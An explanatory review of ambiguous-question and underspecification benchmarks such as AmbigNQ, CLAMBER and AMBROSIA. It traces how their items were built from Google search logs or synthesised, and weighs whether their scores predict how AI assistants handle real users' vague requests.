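# Do ambiguous-question benchmarks predict how AI assistants handle real users' requests?

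## What ambiguous-question benchmarks test, and what it means for a score to carry over

An ambiguous-question benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to test how a language model handles questions with more than one possible meaning. Some of these benchmarks test only whether the model notices the ambiguity. Others test whether it then asks the user which meaning they intended, or whether it can answer every meaning correctly. Researchers often treat the scores as evidence about AI assistants in everyday use. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested models on *CLAMBER*, a benchmark of about 12,000 items, and concluded that the models of the time were of limited practical use in identifying and clarifying users' ambiguous queries. That is a claim about real users, so it depends on how closely the benchmark's questions resemble the requests those users send.

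A typical benchmark question is "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?", which Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AMBIGQA*, took from a collection of Google searches. The person could have wanted either of two dates found on Wikipedia, although the question looks as if it has one answer. The film had its world premiere in London on 4 November 2001 and reached British and American cinemas on 16 November.

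"Write a speech for my sister's wedding" is an ordinary request to an assistant, and its meaning is clear. But a good speech depends on the couple's names, how long the speaker has, the family's taste in jokes and a story or two about the sister, none of which the request includes.

### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request is ambiguous when it has two or more readings that call for different answers. It is underspecified when it leaves out information that a good answer depends on, whether or not its wording has several readings. The film question is ambiguous because once the model knows which release the person had in mind, it can find the rest on Wikipedia. The wedding request is underspecified because it has one reading, but only the user can supply the missing facts. In both cases the assistant can ask the user a clarifying question, before or instead of answering, to learn what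 they meant. For the film, it can ask which of the two releases they meant, but for the speech it first has to work out what it needs to know.

The two properties also have formal definitions. *AMBROSIA* (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) deals with questions that a program translates into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It defines a question as ambiguous if the question could stand for at least two SQL queries that return different results on a given database.

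*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification using a set of variables, the rules that connect them and the values known so far. Many complete assignments of values may fit the rules and the known facts. The problem has an answer if they all give the target variable the same value, and is underspecified if they don't. For example, "an animal that can swim" could be a penguin or a dolphin. The degree of underspecification, *k*, is the smallest number of missing facts that would settle the target, whatever those facts turned out to be.

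*QuestBench* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity from underspecification by when each arises. Ambiguity arises while the model is turning the words into a problem, because the words fit several problems. Underspecification arises afterwards, when there is one problem but some of its values are missing, as in a sum where Janet had "some eggs" and ate one.

These definitions are too strict for everyday requests. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, describes an underspecified request as unsolvable without the missing information. But an assistant can write the wedding speech at once, and the speech will probably be bland. Requests like this have no single correct answer to score against, so they fit badly into a benchmark.

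Researchers do not use "ambiguity" and "underspecification" consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in common speech, a sentence is often called ambiguous merely because it is underspecific, as with "Jane's sister will come to visit" when Jane has several sisters. Zhang, Qin and colleagues include both "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", which lacks details, and "Tell me about the source of Nile", which could refer to the river or to a board game, in their taxonomy of ambiguous queries. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead classes words with several meanings as underspecification. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies missing information, despite its name. Readers therefore have to look at a benchmark's items to know which property it covers.

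Whether information is ambiguous or missing affects results. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports tests of agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, in which a piece of the instructions was either ambiguous or missing. Missing information reduced success more than ambiguous information did. Yet agents finished 5.2 percentage points more often when a constraint on how to do the task was missing than when it was ambiguous and they at least had something to ask about. Every finished run with the constraint missing failed the check for it.

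### Four abilities behind one score

An assistant that deals well with the film question may draw on four abilities:

- judging that the request is ambiguous;
- listing the readings, here the premiere and the cinema release;
- asking a question whose answer would separate them;
- using the reply, so that a user who says "cinemas" gets 16 November.

Benchmarks cover different parts of this list. Min and colleagues test whether a model can list the readings of a question. The model must find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one. They deliberately left out clarifying questions, because a full list helps the searcher immediately instead of prolonging the session. A high score on their task is therefore no evidence that a model would ask a clarifying question. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) divides clarification into deciding when to ask, deciding what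 to ask, and responding to the reply. It evaluates only the decision to ask and the response. GPT-3.5 wrote the clarifying questions after it was given all the readings, which no deployed assistant has.

A request can also be ambiguous without needing a clarifying question. Zhang and Choi give the example "She's from Boston". There is a Boston in Georgia, but hardly any speaker means it, so an assistant that asked which Boston the user meant would waste their time. A benchmark that gives credit for every ambiguity a model flags could reward such questions.

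There is good evidence that the abilities come apart. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave models shortened descriptions of software problems, along with a simulated user who had the full description. When the prompt made interaction compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Without that prompt, models mostly asked nothing. Qwen 3 Coder had trouble with the replies: it would learn from the user which file to change and then search the code for the file anyway. It solved 52% of the problems where it had received file locations and 55% of those where it had not. (The problems in the two groups differ, so the gap alone proves little, but the records of its runs show the repeated searching.)

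Huang and colleagues assess how well a model gathers information separately from whether it answers correctly. They point out that on MediQ, a medical benchmark with incomplete cases, a mid-sized model answers roughly 60–70% of cases correctly from the incomplete information alone. Anyone who looked only at final answers would credit it with gathering information it never gathered. Their measure, final sufficiency, records whether the facts a model collected determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gives. On their logic problems, models answered correctly when they received all the missing facts, so their failures came from the search for those facts. With two facts missing, models underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it.

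### Three ways to build a benchmark

Researchers can label existing questions, write ambiguous ones, or remove details from complete ones.

| Method | Example | Starting material | Source of the correct readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label existing questions | AmbigNQ (Min and colleagues) | Google searches | Annotators look for every plausible answer in Wikipedia |
| Write ambiguous questions | AMBROSIA (Saparina and Lapata) | Databases generated for the purpose | Each reading has its own SQL query |
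| Remove details | Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | 500 complete reports of software issues | The original report |

Labelling produces what could be called retrofitted ambiguity. The people who typed the searches behind AmbigNQ did not intend their questions to be ambiguous, and annotators found the second reading later, often only after reading Wikipedia. Min and colleagues therefore describe ambiguity as depending on both the question and the evidence. The film question has two answers partly because an encyclopedia article records a premiere.

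The other two methods create ambiguity artificially. Saparina and Lapata wanted questions that stay ambiguous even when the model can see the whole database, so they built the databases first. One database lists gyms and their classes, and several of the gyms offer yoga. Annotators then wrote questions such as "What activities does each gym offer?", which can mean either the classes that all the gyms share or a separate list for each gym. The best model they tested found 31% of the correct queries for ambiguous questions and 66% for unambiguous ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took issue reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that human reviewers had judged complete, and had GPT-4o cut them down. The shortened reports may not resemble real requests.

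Some benchmarks combine methods. CLAMBER includes questions from AmbigQA alongside questions about entities that another research team invented so that no model could know them. Changing the proportions of these very different sources would change a model's average score even if the model stayed the same.

### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for people, requests and settings outside the test.

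Suppose a model answers the film question with only the November 16 date. It may have failed to identify the second reading, or it may have identified it but lacked the premiere date. If the score counts both as failures to handle ambiguity, it partly measures knowledge of films, which weakens its construct validity. Now suppose the model handles such questions perfectly but writes the wedding speech without asking for any names. The score measured a real ability, but that ability did not extend to the requests that mattered, so the score lacks external validity.

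Weaknesses of this kind are common across the field. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, about 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, so current practice may differ. It recommends that researchers separately measure each component of an ability that has several, which applies directly to ambiguity.

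Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, add that validity is a property of a claim and its evidence, not of a test alone. They take this from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955 that one validates "only a principle for making inferences". An AmbigNQ score may be sound evidence that a model can list the readings of factual search queries, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will ask a customer for clarification when it should. Salaudeen and colleagues list unrepresentative samples, unrealistic test conditions and change over time among the usual threats to external validity.

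### The requests a score should describe

Judging a benchmark's external validity requires specifying which requests its score should describe. The 2024 framework paper *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* proposes defining every measurement as an amount of some concept in a population of instances. Here the concept is good handling of ambiguous and underspecified requests, and the population is the requests people send to deployed assistants.

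A real user's request comes with the conversation so far, the tools the assistant can use, and a user who may or may not be willing to answer questions, all of which affect what counts as ambiguous. Zhang and Choi observe that speakers leave out details because listeners can infer them from context. If the user mentioned twenty messages ago that her sister Ana is marrying in June, "my sister's wedding" needs less clarification than it would on its own. In the software tasks of Vijayvargiya and colleagues, an agent could find out which file to change by searching the code, so it didn't need to ask. A benchmark of bare questions removes these ways to fill in missing details, and can make a model look worse or better than it would be in use.

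There is also no single population of real users. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes tests built from the Russian-language traffic of one company's internal assistant and reports no validation in other organisations. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, note that search-log collections like Natural Questions, the Google dataset behind AmbigNQ, reflect one product and what its users believed it could do. People who expected a search engine to return a list of pages had little reason to ask it to write a speech.

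Rankings can also change from one test set to another. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of agents by Bandel and colleagues in which correlations between rankings on different benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Those benchmarks did not concern ambiguity, but the lower figure is a reason not to assume that the best model on one set of questions will be the best on another.

### Why researchers use constructed benchmarks

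Researchers have good reasons to build artificial requests, even though real ones are so different. One is that somebody must know the correct reading, and nobody can go back and ask the person who searched for the Harry Potter film what they wanted. Vijayvargiya and colleagues considered using software reports that were vague to begin with, but decided against it because no complete version existed to show what the right solution was or whether asking had helped.

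Constructed tests are also repeatable. Two live users will answer the same clarifying question differently, and one may give up halfway. Prepared replies keep the conditions the same for every model, and researchers can rerun the test a year later.

Unlike logs of real conversations, ambiguous-question benchmarks let researchers control one factor at a time. Huang and colleagues vary the number of missing facts from one to four where the problem permits. They also give each opening problem several possible hidden answers, so a model cannot succeed by always guessing the most likely one.

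Invented questions, such as one about gyms, also avoid a privacy problem. People tell assistants about their health, their families and their employers' business, so a company cannot simply publish real conversations for other researchers to check.

Bowman and Dahl accept part of this case, agreeing that naturally occurring text often fails to isolate the skill of interest and that a model's factual knowledge can dominate the score. But they also warn that experts who write test items tend towards phenomena that researchers already study. They consider this useful for diagnosing a particular failure but harmful in a benchmark meant to give broad coverage. By this standard, AMBROSIA is good for testing whether a model misreads "each", but it doesn't measure how many users' requests depend on that word.

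## How search queries became ambiguous-question datasets

AmbigNQ and the datasets built from it start from questions that people typed into Google before 2018. One group at Google built Natural Questions (NQ) from the search log. A second Google group kept only the NQ questions with short answers, a subset known as NQ-Open. Min and colleagues then looked through part of NQ-Open for questions with several answers. Each group had sensible reasons for its choices, but none was trying to keep a typical mix of ambiguous questions.

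### From the search log to Natural Questions

*Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) considered only queries of eight words or more that several users had sent within a short period. The Harry Potter question is long enough, at eleven words. "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could be about the country or the American state, is too short at six words, as is "Write a speech for my sister's wedding" at seven. The researchers preferred long queries because they are more complex and so test language understanding better. But long queries probably also contain more of the details that make clear what the person means.

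The rule that several users must have typed the same query removes almost all personal questions, such as one about a user's sister, because strangers rarely type the same personal question in the same week. It also means that an NQ question has no single author. Several people searched for the film's release date in the same words, and some may have wanted the date of the premiere while others wanted the date of the cinema release.

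A query also had to match one of five grammatical patterns, which were meant to discard queries that weren't questions. The film question fits the first pattern, in which "who", "when" or "where" comes directly before a form of "do". Another pattern matches phrases such as "american comedian on have i got news for you". A manual check found that the patterns accepted most long questions except those beginning "how to". That exception matters for assistants because good advice on how to do something often depends on who is asking.

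Finally, the researchers ran each query through Google and kept it only if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results. They describe the outcome as a probability distribution over pairs of a question *q* and a page *d*:

p(q, d) = p_b(q) / b

Here *d* is the highest-ranked Wikipedia page for *q*, p_b(q) is the probability of drawing *q* before this step, and *b* is the total probability of all queries that have such a page. Dividing by *b* makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. A percentage measured on NQ therefore applies only to questions for which Google found a Wikipedia page, and other queries could have a very different rate of ambiguity.

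About 50 annotators then worked through the questions, spending an average of 80 seconds on each. An annotator first saw the question without the Wikipedia page and judged whether it was good or bad. A good question asked for facts and had an entity or an explanation as its answer. Their instructions were to mark a question as bad if it was ambiguous or incomprehensible, relied on a clearly false assumption, asked for opinions or did not clearly ask for facts. They looked for the answer on the page only after accepting the question.

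According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, annotators marked 14% of the training questions as bad and found no answer on the page for another 37%. They found a short answer for 35%, a yes or no for 1%, and only a long answer, such as a paragraph or a table, for 13%. The 14% covers every reason for rejecting a question, so annotators rejected at most 14% for ambiguity.

### The short-answer rule in NQ-Open

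For *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) needed questions for a system that searches all of Wikipedia by itself. They kept the NQ questions that had short answers, discarded the accompanying pages, and dropped any answer longer than five tokens (words or pieces of words), because longer answers tend to look like extracts. This left 87,925 of NQ's 307,373 training questions (29%), and they set aside a random tenth of these for development. Google had kept NQ's test set hidden, so they tested on NQ's development set, where 3,610 of the 7,830 questions remained (46%).

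Much of the gap between 29% and 46% probably comes from the number of annotators. One person annotated each question in the original training set, while five annotated each question in the original development set, and a short answer from any of the five was enough to keep the question. If annotators decide independently, a question so ambiguous that only one in five would answer it has a 20% chance of entering NQ-Open's training or development data and a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of entering its test data.

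So visibly ambiguous questions could get through, especially into the test set. Min and colleagues found that 34.6% of the annotations behind NQ-Open's test questions contained no short answer, and that for about a third of the questions, most annotators gave no short answer. Some of those annotators presumably rejected the question and others found no answer on the page, but the figures don't separate the two.

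### How AmbigNQ's annotators found second readings

Min and colleagues collected their annotations in February and March 2020 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers called generators each received a question and a search box restricted to English Wikipedia. The generator listed the answers and edited the question to fit each one, for example by adding "in cinemas" to the film question. For development and test questions, two generators worked separately, and a validator then accepted, rejected or combined their answers. Training questions had one generator and no validator.

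The answer to some questions, such as "When does the new family guy season come out?", depends on when the person asks. Generators rewrote these questions to cover up to three of the most recent events before 1 January 2018, so they listed seasons 14, 15 and 16 as separate readings of this one. The question was ambiguous only because it no longer had its date. Anyone who typed it in September 2017 almost certainly meant season 16, which began that October.

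The 14,042 questions in AmbigNQ fall into three parts:

| Part | Questions | NQ annotators per question | AmbigNQ workers per question | Questions with several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10,036 | 1 | 1 generator | 47% |
| Development | 2,002 | 1 | 2 generators, and a validator where they differed | 51% |
| Test | 2,004 | 5 | 2 generators, and a validator where they differed | 56% |

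Min and colleagues attribute the low training figure to the single generator, who would have missed some answers, and the gap between development and test to NQ-Open's uneven filtering. If NQ's annotators did remove some ambiguous questions, this gap would be expected, because the test set had the looser filter. But the looser filter also let in more questions that were difficult for other reasons, so the five-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of removing ambiguous questions.

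Min and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 100 development items by type of ambiguity. An item could belong to more than one type, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Type | Share | What the question asks | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 39% | The season in which Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy* | Informal wedding in season 5, legal wedding in season 7 |
| Property | 27% | The number of episodes in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins* | 25 without a bonus episode, 26 with it |
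| Entity | 23% | Clay Matthews's career total of sacks in American football | 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr., 91.5 for Clay Matthews III |
| Type of answer | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name" | The group Hillsong Live, or its lead singer on the song |
| Time | 13% | The release of the new *Family Guy* season | One date for each of three seasons |
| Several questions in one | 3% | The British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement | Winston Churchill and Victor Hope |

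With only 100 items, the larger shares could easily be off by nine or ten percentage points. Still, the list is more varied than the ambiguous questions people tend to write on purpose. Min and colleagues contrast it with an earlier dataset deliberately built from questions with ambiguous names, a category that makes up one row of the table.

### How far the annotators agreed

Min and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which combines precision (the share of one person's answers that the other also gave) and recall (the share of the other's answers that the first person found):

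F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose one generator lists only the film's cinema release date and the other lists both dates. Scored against the second list, the first has a precision of 1 and a recall of ½, giving an F1 of 67 on a scale of 0 to 100. The actual average F1 between generators on the development set was 60.8, a little lower than in this example, even though the generators were full-time workers who had passed a qualification test.

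Only some of that disagreement reflects mistakes. The two generators' answers matched exactly for 37% of questions, and validators accepted both sets unchanged for another 39%. In the remaining 24%, one generator had missed an answer that the other found or had included an invalid one.

The higher figure, 89.0 F1, is the average agreement between workers and two of the paper's authors on 50 validations. But validators start from the answers that the generators have already found. The 89.0 is decent evidence that people agree on whether a proposed answer is valid, but it doesn't measure how many answers both generators missed. The 60.8 is more relevant to a task that requires every plausible answer. It suggests that some of the reference lists are incomplete, and a model loses points for finding a valid reading that isn't on the list. The problem is probably worst in the training data, where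 nobody checked the single generator's work.

Min and colleagues also checked their labels against the answers in NQ-Open. In 29.4% of development examples, the AmbigNQ answers didn't include the NQ-Open answer. The researchers examined 50 of these examples and judged their own answers correct in 92%. Many of the mismatches were only differences in how much text the annotator had copied, such as "Gerald Scarfe" and "Gerald Anthony Scarfe".

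### Whether the filters removed visible ambiguity

NQ's annotators had instructions to reject questions that looked ambiguous, before AmbigNQ's workers looked for ambiguity. The remaining ambiguity therefore seems to be the kind that people miss when they read the question and find only on Wikipedia. If so, a model could do well on AmbigNQ because it knows a lot about films and sport, and still overlook ambiguity in a request that any attentive person would ask about.

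An NQ annotator had judged each development question good from its text alone and found a short answer. About half of these questions turned out to have several answers when somebody later searched Wikipedia. In those cases, the first annotator had either overlooked the ambiguity or not thought it serious enough to reject the question.

Min and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge from the question alone whether it was ambiguous. It was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. They then had a model rewrite the questions without reading any evidence, and for *Snow White and the Huntsman*, a film released in 2012, it produced a question about filming in 2017. These were small models from 2020, which weakens these findings. A current model may recall the relevant facts without looking them up, and would then recognise many of these ambiguities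 from the question alone.

In a more direct test, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026, *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*) drew 2,000 questions from AmbigNQ, removed 321 whose answers change over time, and relabelled the other 1,679 for a new dataset, QuireQA. None of the relabelled questions received the label for ambiguity visible in the text of a query, such as keyboard noise, an unfinished phrase like "what is the", or a pronoun with nothing to refer to, as in "who sings this".

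But this category is narrow. "What is the capital of Georgia?" doesn't count as surface-detectable under Lee, Park and colleagues' definition, because the reader has to know that there are two Georgias. The category is rare in unfiltered searches too. Lee, Park and colleagues ran pattern-matching rules over ORCAS, a collection of 10.4 million web search queries, and got about 124,000 candidates. They read 6,336 of these and confirmed 1,511. If the same proportion held for all the candidates, there would be about 30,000 such queries, or 0.3% of the collection. At that rate, a sample of 1,679 queries would contain about five. Finding none fits the filtering argument, but a small amount of filtering would be enough to produce that result.

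Some ambiguity that a reader could spot did reach AmbigNQ. A question about "the new family guy season" obviously depends on the date, and one about the prime minister and the viceroy asks for two people. Time-dependent and multi-part questions make up as much as 16% of the sample of 100. Min and colleagues also allowed generators to skip questions that were too ambiguous, which added another filter against obvious ambiguity. Their example of a question that a generator might skip, "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?", had passed both of the earlier selections.

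The ambiguity in AmbigNQ is mostly hidden, but nobody has established how much of that is the result of filtering. Long factual searches may contain little visible ambiguity to begin with. The published NQ data includes the 51% of questions that have no answer, so researchers could run AmbigNQ's procedure on a sample of these and see how many are ambiguous, and in what way. Under either explanation, AmbigNQ contains few of the requests that call for an obvious "which one do you mean?", and this matters more for judging an assistant than which explanation is right.

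### Several answers without several meanings

A question with only one meaning can still have several correct answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues asked 25 annotators where blood goes after it leaves the right ventricle and received 11 distinct short answers. All were correct, and they ranged from "lungs" to a description of the valve and arteries on the way there.

Lee, Park and colleagues argue that AmbigNQ sometimes mistakes this variety for ambiguity. They call a question ambiguous only if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single interpretation. In practice, they treated two answers as sharing an interpretation if one response could include both without making either wrong, irrelevant or misleading. AmbigNQ labels "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" as ambiguous because annotators gave a peak, a state and a country. These all describe the same place,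 so an assistant can give all three without asking the user to clarify. The same applies to a question about a song where one annotator names the band and another names its singer.

By this standard, 206 of the questions labelled ambiguous were unambiguous, while 15 labelled unambiguous had a competing reading that the original workers had missed. Since 414 questions were labelled ambiguous in the end, about 605 must have had that label at the start, and roughly a third of them lost it. Questions like the one about the film can still count as ambiguous under the stricter test. Lee, Park and colleagues kept "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" as ambiguous because the family first appeared in a short in 1987 and got its own prime-time show in 1989.

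The new labels also have limits. The researchers did all the labelling themselves, and two of them agreed on 88% of a shared set of 150 queries. The original workers' labels were correct under their instructions, because Min and colleagues wanted every distinct answer, such as a list of places or singers. Those labels become a problem when someone uses them to judge whether an assistant should have asked a clarifying question. Answering the pine tree question directly is sensible, but a model would lose marks for it on a benchmark that relies on the AmbigNQ label.

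### What "over half" refers to

AmbigNQ is best known for finding that over half of its questions are ambiguous. Min and colleagues state this about NQ-Open, but later researchers have often applied it too broadly. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) cites it as a finding about naturally occurring factual questions, and *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) applies it to Natural Questions (NQ) as a whole. NQ-Open retains only 29% of NQ's training questions, so the result doesn't cover the other 71%. If half of the retained questions are ambiguous, they make up about 14% of NQ's training data. The true share of ambiguous questions in NQ could be much higher, but it could also be well under half.

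Lee, Chang and Toutanova kept only questions with answers when they built NQ-Open. *Do LLMs Understand Ambiguity in Text?* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2024) is therefore mistaken in saying that around 50% of NQ-Open questions have no answer label because annotators perceived them as ambiguous. The figure resembles the 51% of questions in the full NQ that have no answer, most of which lack one because the annotator found nothing suitable on the page.

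The confusion carried over into their experiment. They tested GPT-4o on 1,000 random questions from AmbigNQ's training data, which they describe as ambiguous, and found that adding context to a question raised the similarity between the model's answer and the reference from 0.759 to 0.789. But they also counted 879 questions with a single answer. That count may be wrong, since only 53% of the full training data has a single answer. Either way, a large share of the test questions weren't ambiguous according to the dataset, so the improvement may be real but is not good evidence about how GPT-4o handles ambiguity.

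### The datasets that reuse these questions

Stelmakh and colleagues began with the 7,207 AmbigNQ questions that at least one annotator had found ambiguous. They objected that AmbigNQ's lists of answers may not help someone who doesn't know why there are several. For example, a person who asks who ruled France in 1830 and receives two names also needs to know that there was a revolution that year. They therefore had 27 trained annotators write one paragraph per question, giving all the short answers and explaining how they relate.

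ASQA leaves out 417 questions with more than six readings because a readable paragraph couldn't cover them all. It also leaves out 474 questions, 7% of those the annotators worked on, because annotators doubted the readings AmbigNQ supplied, though some of those doubts may have been misunderstandings. The finished dataset has 6,316 questions and lacks the most ambiguous ones.

CAmbigNQ provides a clarifying question for each of its 5,653 ambiguous questions, something AmbigNQ deliberately left out. The dataset comes from *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023). InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, drafted the clarifying questions, and people revised them where necessary. A model has to detect the ambiguity, write a clarifying question and use the reply to answer the original question.

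SituatedQA makes the missing context explicit by adding the date or place of asking to a question, and CondAmbigQA does so by attaching to each answer the condition under which it holds. QuireQA mixes its relabelled AmbigNQ questions with 1,611 from ORCAS, 1,013 instructions people wrote to train a model, and 400 questions GPT-4o wrote about people and things that share a name. Lee, Park and colleagues left out questions that depend on the user, such as "What's my IP address?", and acknowledge that the result may not match the queries deployed systems receive.

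AmbigNQ, ASQA and CAmbigNQ test different skills, but they can't serve as independent checks on whether a result holds for other kinds of requests, because they use overlapping selections from the same Google queries. Those queries all had at least eight words and a Wikipedia page near the top of the results. If AmbigNQ's workers missed an interpretation of a question, the later datasets may well lack it too. Stelmakh and colleagues also warn that ASQA's annotators agreed with one another partly because they had all received the same interpretations from AmbigNQ.

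### The defence that real people asked these questions

The main argument for all these datasets is that their questions came from people who wanted to know the answer. Lee, Chang and Toutanova make this argument by comparing such questions with those in SQuAD, whose annotators wrote questions about a paragraph they were shown, and TriviaQA, which consists of quiz questions. People who already know the answer tend to leave hints in their questions, and SQuAD's annotators also tended to reuse words from the paragraph.

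In their experiments, who wrote the questions, and why, changed which search system looked better. On SQuAD and TriviaQA, BM25, a standard search method based on matching words, was good enough to find the right passages. On NQ and two other datasets of real queries, a trained search model led to exactly correct answers 6 to 19 percentage points more often than BM25 did. This is a good reason to prefer real questions when they are available.

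AmbigNQ has an advantage over invented questions because its questions come from real search queries, so the wording is natural and nobody planted the second reading. As Stelmakh and colleagues point out, people often ask ambiguous questions because they lack the background to know that there is more than one answer. Someone who sets out to write an ambiguous question already has that background and may struggle to imagine being without it.

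The defence doesn't establish what the searchers wanted. AmbigNQ's workers recorded the answers that Wikipedia supports, not the one a searcher had in mind. Min and colleagues looked at 15 cases in which their model gave only one of several correct answers. In four, they thought the model had arguably picked the most likely reading, such as the well-known performer of a song rather than its obscure writer. In the other 11, they found it hard to favour one answer. This suggests many of the ambiguities are real, but the evidence is a few researchers' judgement of 15 questions, made without knowing the searcher's location, the date or the previous search.

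The fact that the searchers didn't know the answers doesn't make the selected queries typical of Google searches, let alone of what people now send to assistants. Someone who types "who sings this" doesn't know the answer either, but the eight-word minimum would have removed that query before any annotator saw it.

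## How synthetic ambiguity is made, and whether it resembles the real thing

The Natural Questions filters excluded requests like "who sings this". Researchers who want such requests can create them instead of searching old logs, and they then know which readings each request has because they chose those readings. But users rarely try to be ambiguous, so a request designed to be ambiguous may differ from one a user sent without noticing the ambiguity. Researchers create ambiguous requests in four main ways, and some have tested how realistic the results are.

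### Writing questions to fit a template

The AMBROSIA question "What activities does each gym offer?" follows a template. Saparina and Lapata took a sentence pattern that has two readings, such as one containing "each", and paired it with a database in which those readings lead to different results.

AMBROSIA's labels are unusually reliable because anyone can run the SQL query for each reading and see whether the results differ. But the template fixes which kinds of ambiguity the benchmark contains, and it doesn't record which reading people usually mean. Someone who asks about "each gym" probably wants a separate list for every gym. An assistant that gave only those lists would satisfy most users, yet AMBROSIA would count the other query as missing.

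### Filling a taxonomy with a language model

Zhang, Qin and colleagues took a broader approach with CLAMBER. They listed the ways a request can be unclear, then filled the categories with questions, some from existing datasets and some from a language model. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) gives CLAMBER's three main branches as epistemic misalignment, where the request clashes with what the model knows; linguistic ambiguity, where its words have several meanings; and aleatoric output, where the answer depends on details the user hasn't given, as in the request for gift ideas for a mother. ClarifyMT-Bench applies the same approach to conversations with several turns.

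A taxonomy ensures that even rare kinds of ambiguity get enough items for a meaningful score. But researchers then choose how many items each category gets, and their choice may have little to do with how often users send such requests. A language model given a category's description will probably also write obvious examples of it, whereas real requests often fit a category badly or fall into two at once.

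### Removing details from complete requests

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) started from 750 programming problems with known solutions. It used GPT-4o to rewrite each problem in three ways, which gave 2,250 test items for coding assistants.

| What GPT-4o did | Original request | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the goal | "Given a list of integers, return the sum of all even numbers." | "I have a list of integers. Write a function to process them." |
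| Removed constraints | "Find the shortest palindrome that starts with the given string." | "Write a function that finds a palindrome using the given string." |
| Made the terms vague | "Sort the list of dictionaries by the 'id' key." | "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'." |

Three senior software engineers reviewed the results, and the team discarded or rewrote about 12% of them. The remaining changes are still drastic. GPT-4o solved 89% of the problems when it had the missing information and 9% when it didn't. Nobody could guess from "process them" that the user wanted the sum of the even numbers. People do send vague requests to coding assistants, but someone who wants a sum will seldom leave that out.

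In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) first studied what people leave out of their questions, and then removed details themselves. Their benchmark, UNDERSPEC-DR, is for deep research agents, which search through many documents and write a long report with citations. Three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science used one such agent, DR Tulu, for two weeks on questions from their own work. When an answer fell short, they rewrote the question until they were satisfied with the answer. DR Tulu couldn't continue a conversation, so each version of the question had to make sense by itself.

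The logs gave 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Wen and colleagues sorted this information into three types:

- scope, such as a period, place or population (missing from 45% of the 176 first questions);
- precise terminology (37%);
- preferences about the answer, such as its format or the criteria for a comparison (33%).

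About a fifth of the first questions lacked more than one type.

This is a better basis than guesswork, but the logs come from only three people. They also contain only questions whose first answer disappointed the user, so 176 out of 203 isn't an estimate of how often researchers leave something out. Users may also have learned some of the added information, such as a technical term, from the first answer, in which case they didn't omit it from the original question.

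GPT-5.4 mini then removed the same types of information from the questions in three existing benchmarks. For example, a question about how temperature affects the trapping nets of *Duddingtonia flagrans* became one about the nets of "a fungus". Where the original contained the relevant information, the model produced one version without scope, one without precise terms, one without preferences and one without any of the important details. Two of the researchers checked the results and revised 6% to sound more natural and 8% to hide the terminology properly.

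### What the missing details cost a research agent

Wen and colleagues gave the complete and the shortened questions to three agents. A language model graded each report from 0 to 1 on how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. The table gives the average score for complete questions, then for questions without any of the important details.

| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
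|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.46 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |

Smaller omissions often reduced performance too. Removing only the scope significantly lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark. Making the terms vague also did so in seven, and removing preferences did so in four.

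For the two agents that cite their sources, the share of cited documents that supported the agent's claims didn't fall significantly, so users would receive a well-sourced report on a somewhat different question. The agents' searches covered more ground and used fewer words from the user's question, and more of the search terms came from neither the question nor the documents found so far. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were filling the gaps with what they had learned in training.

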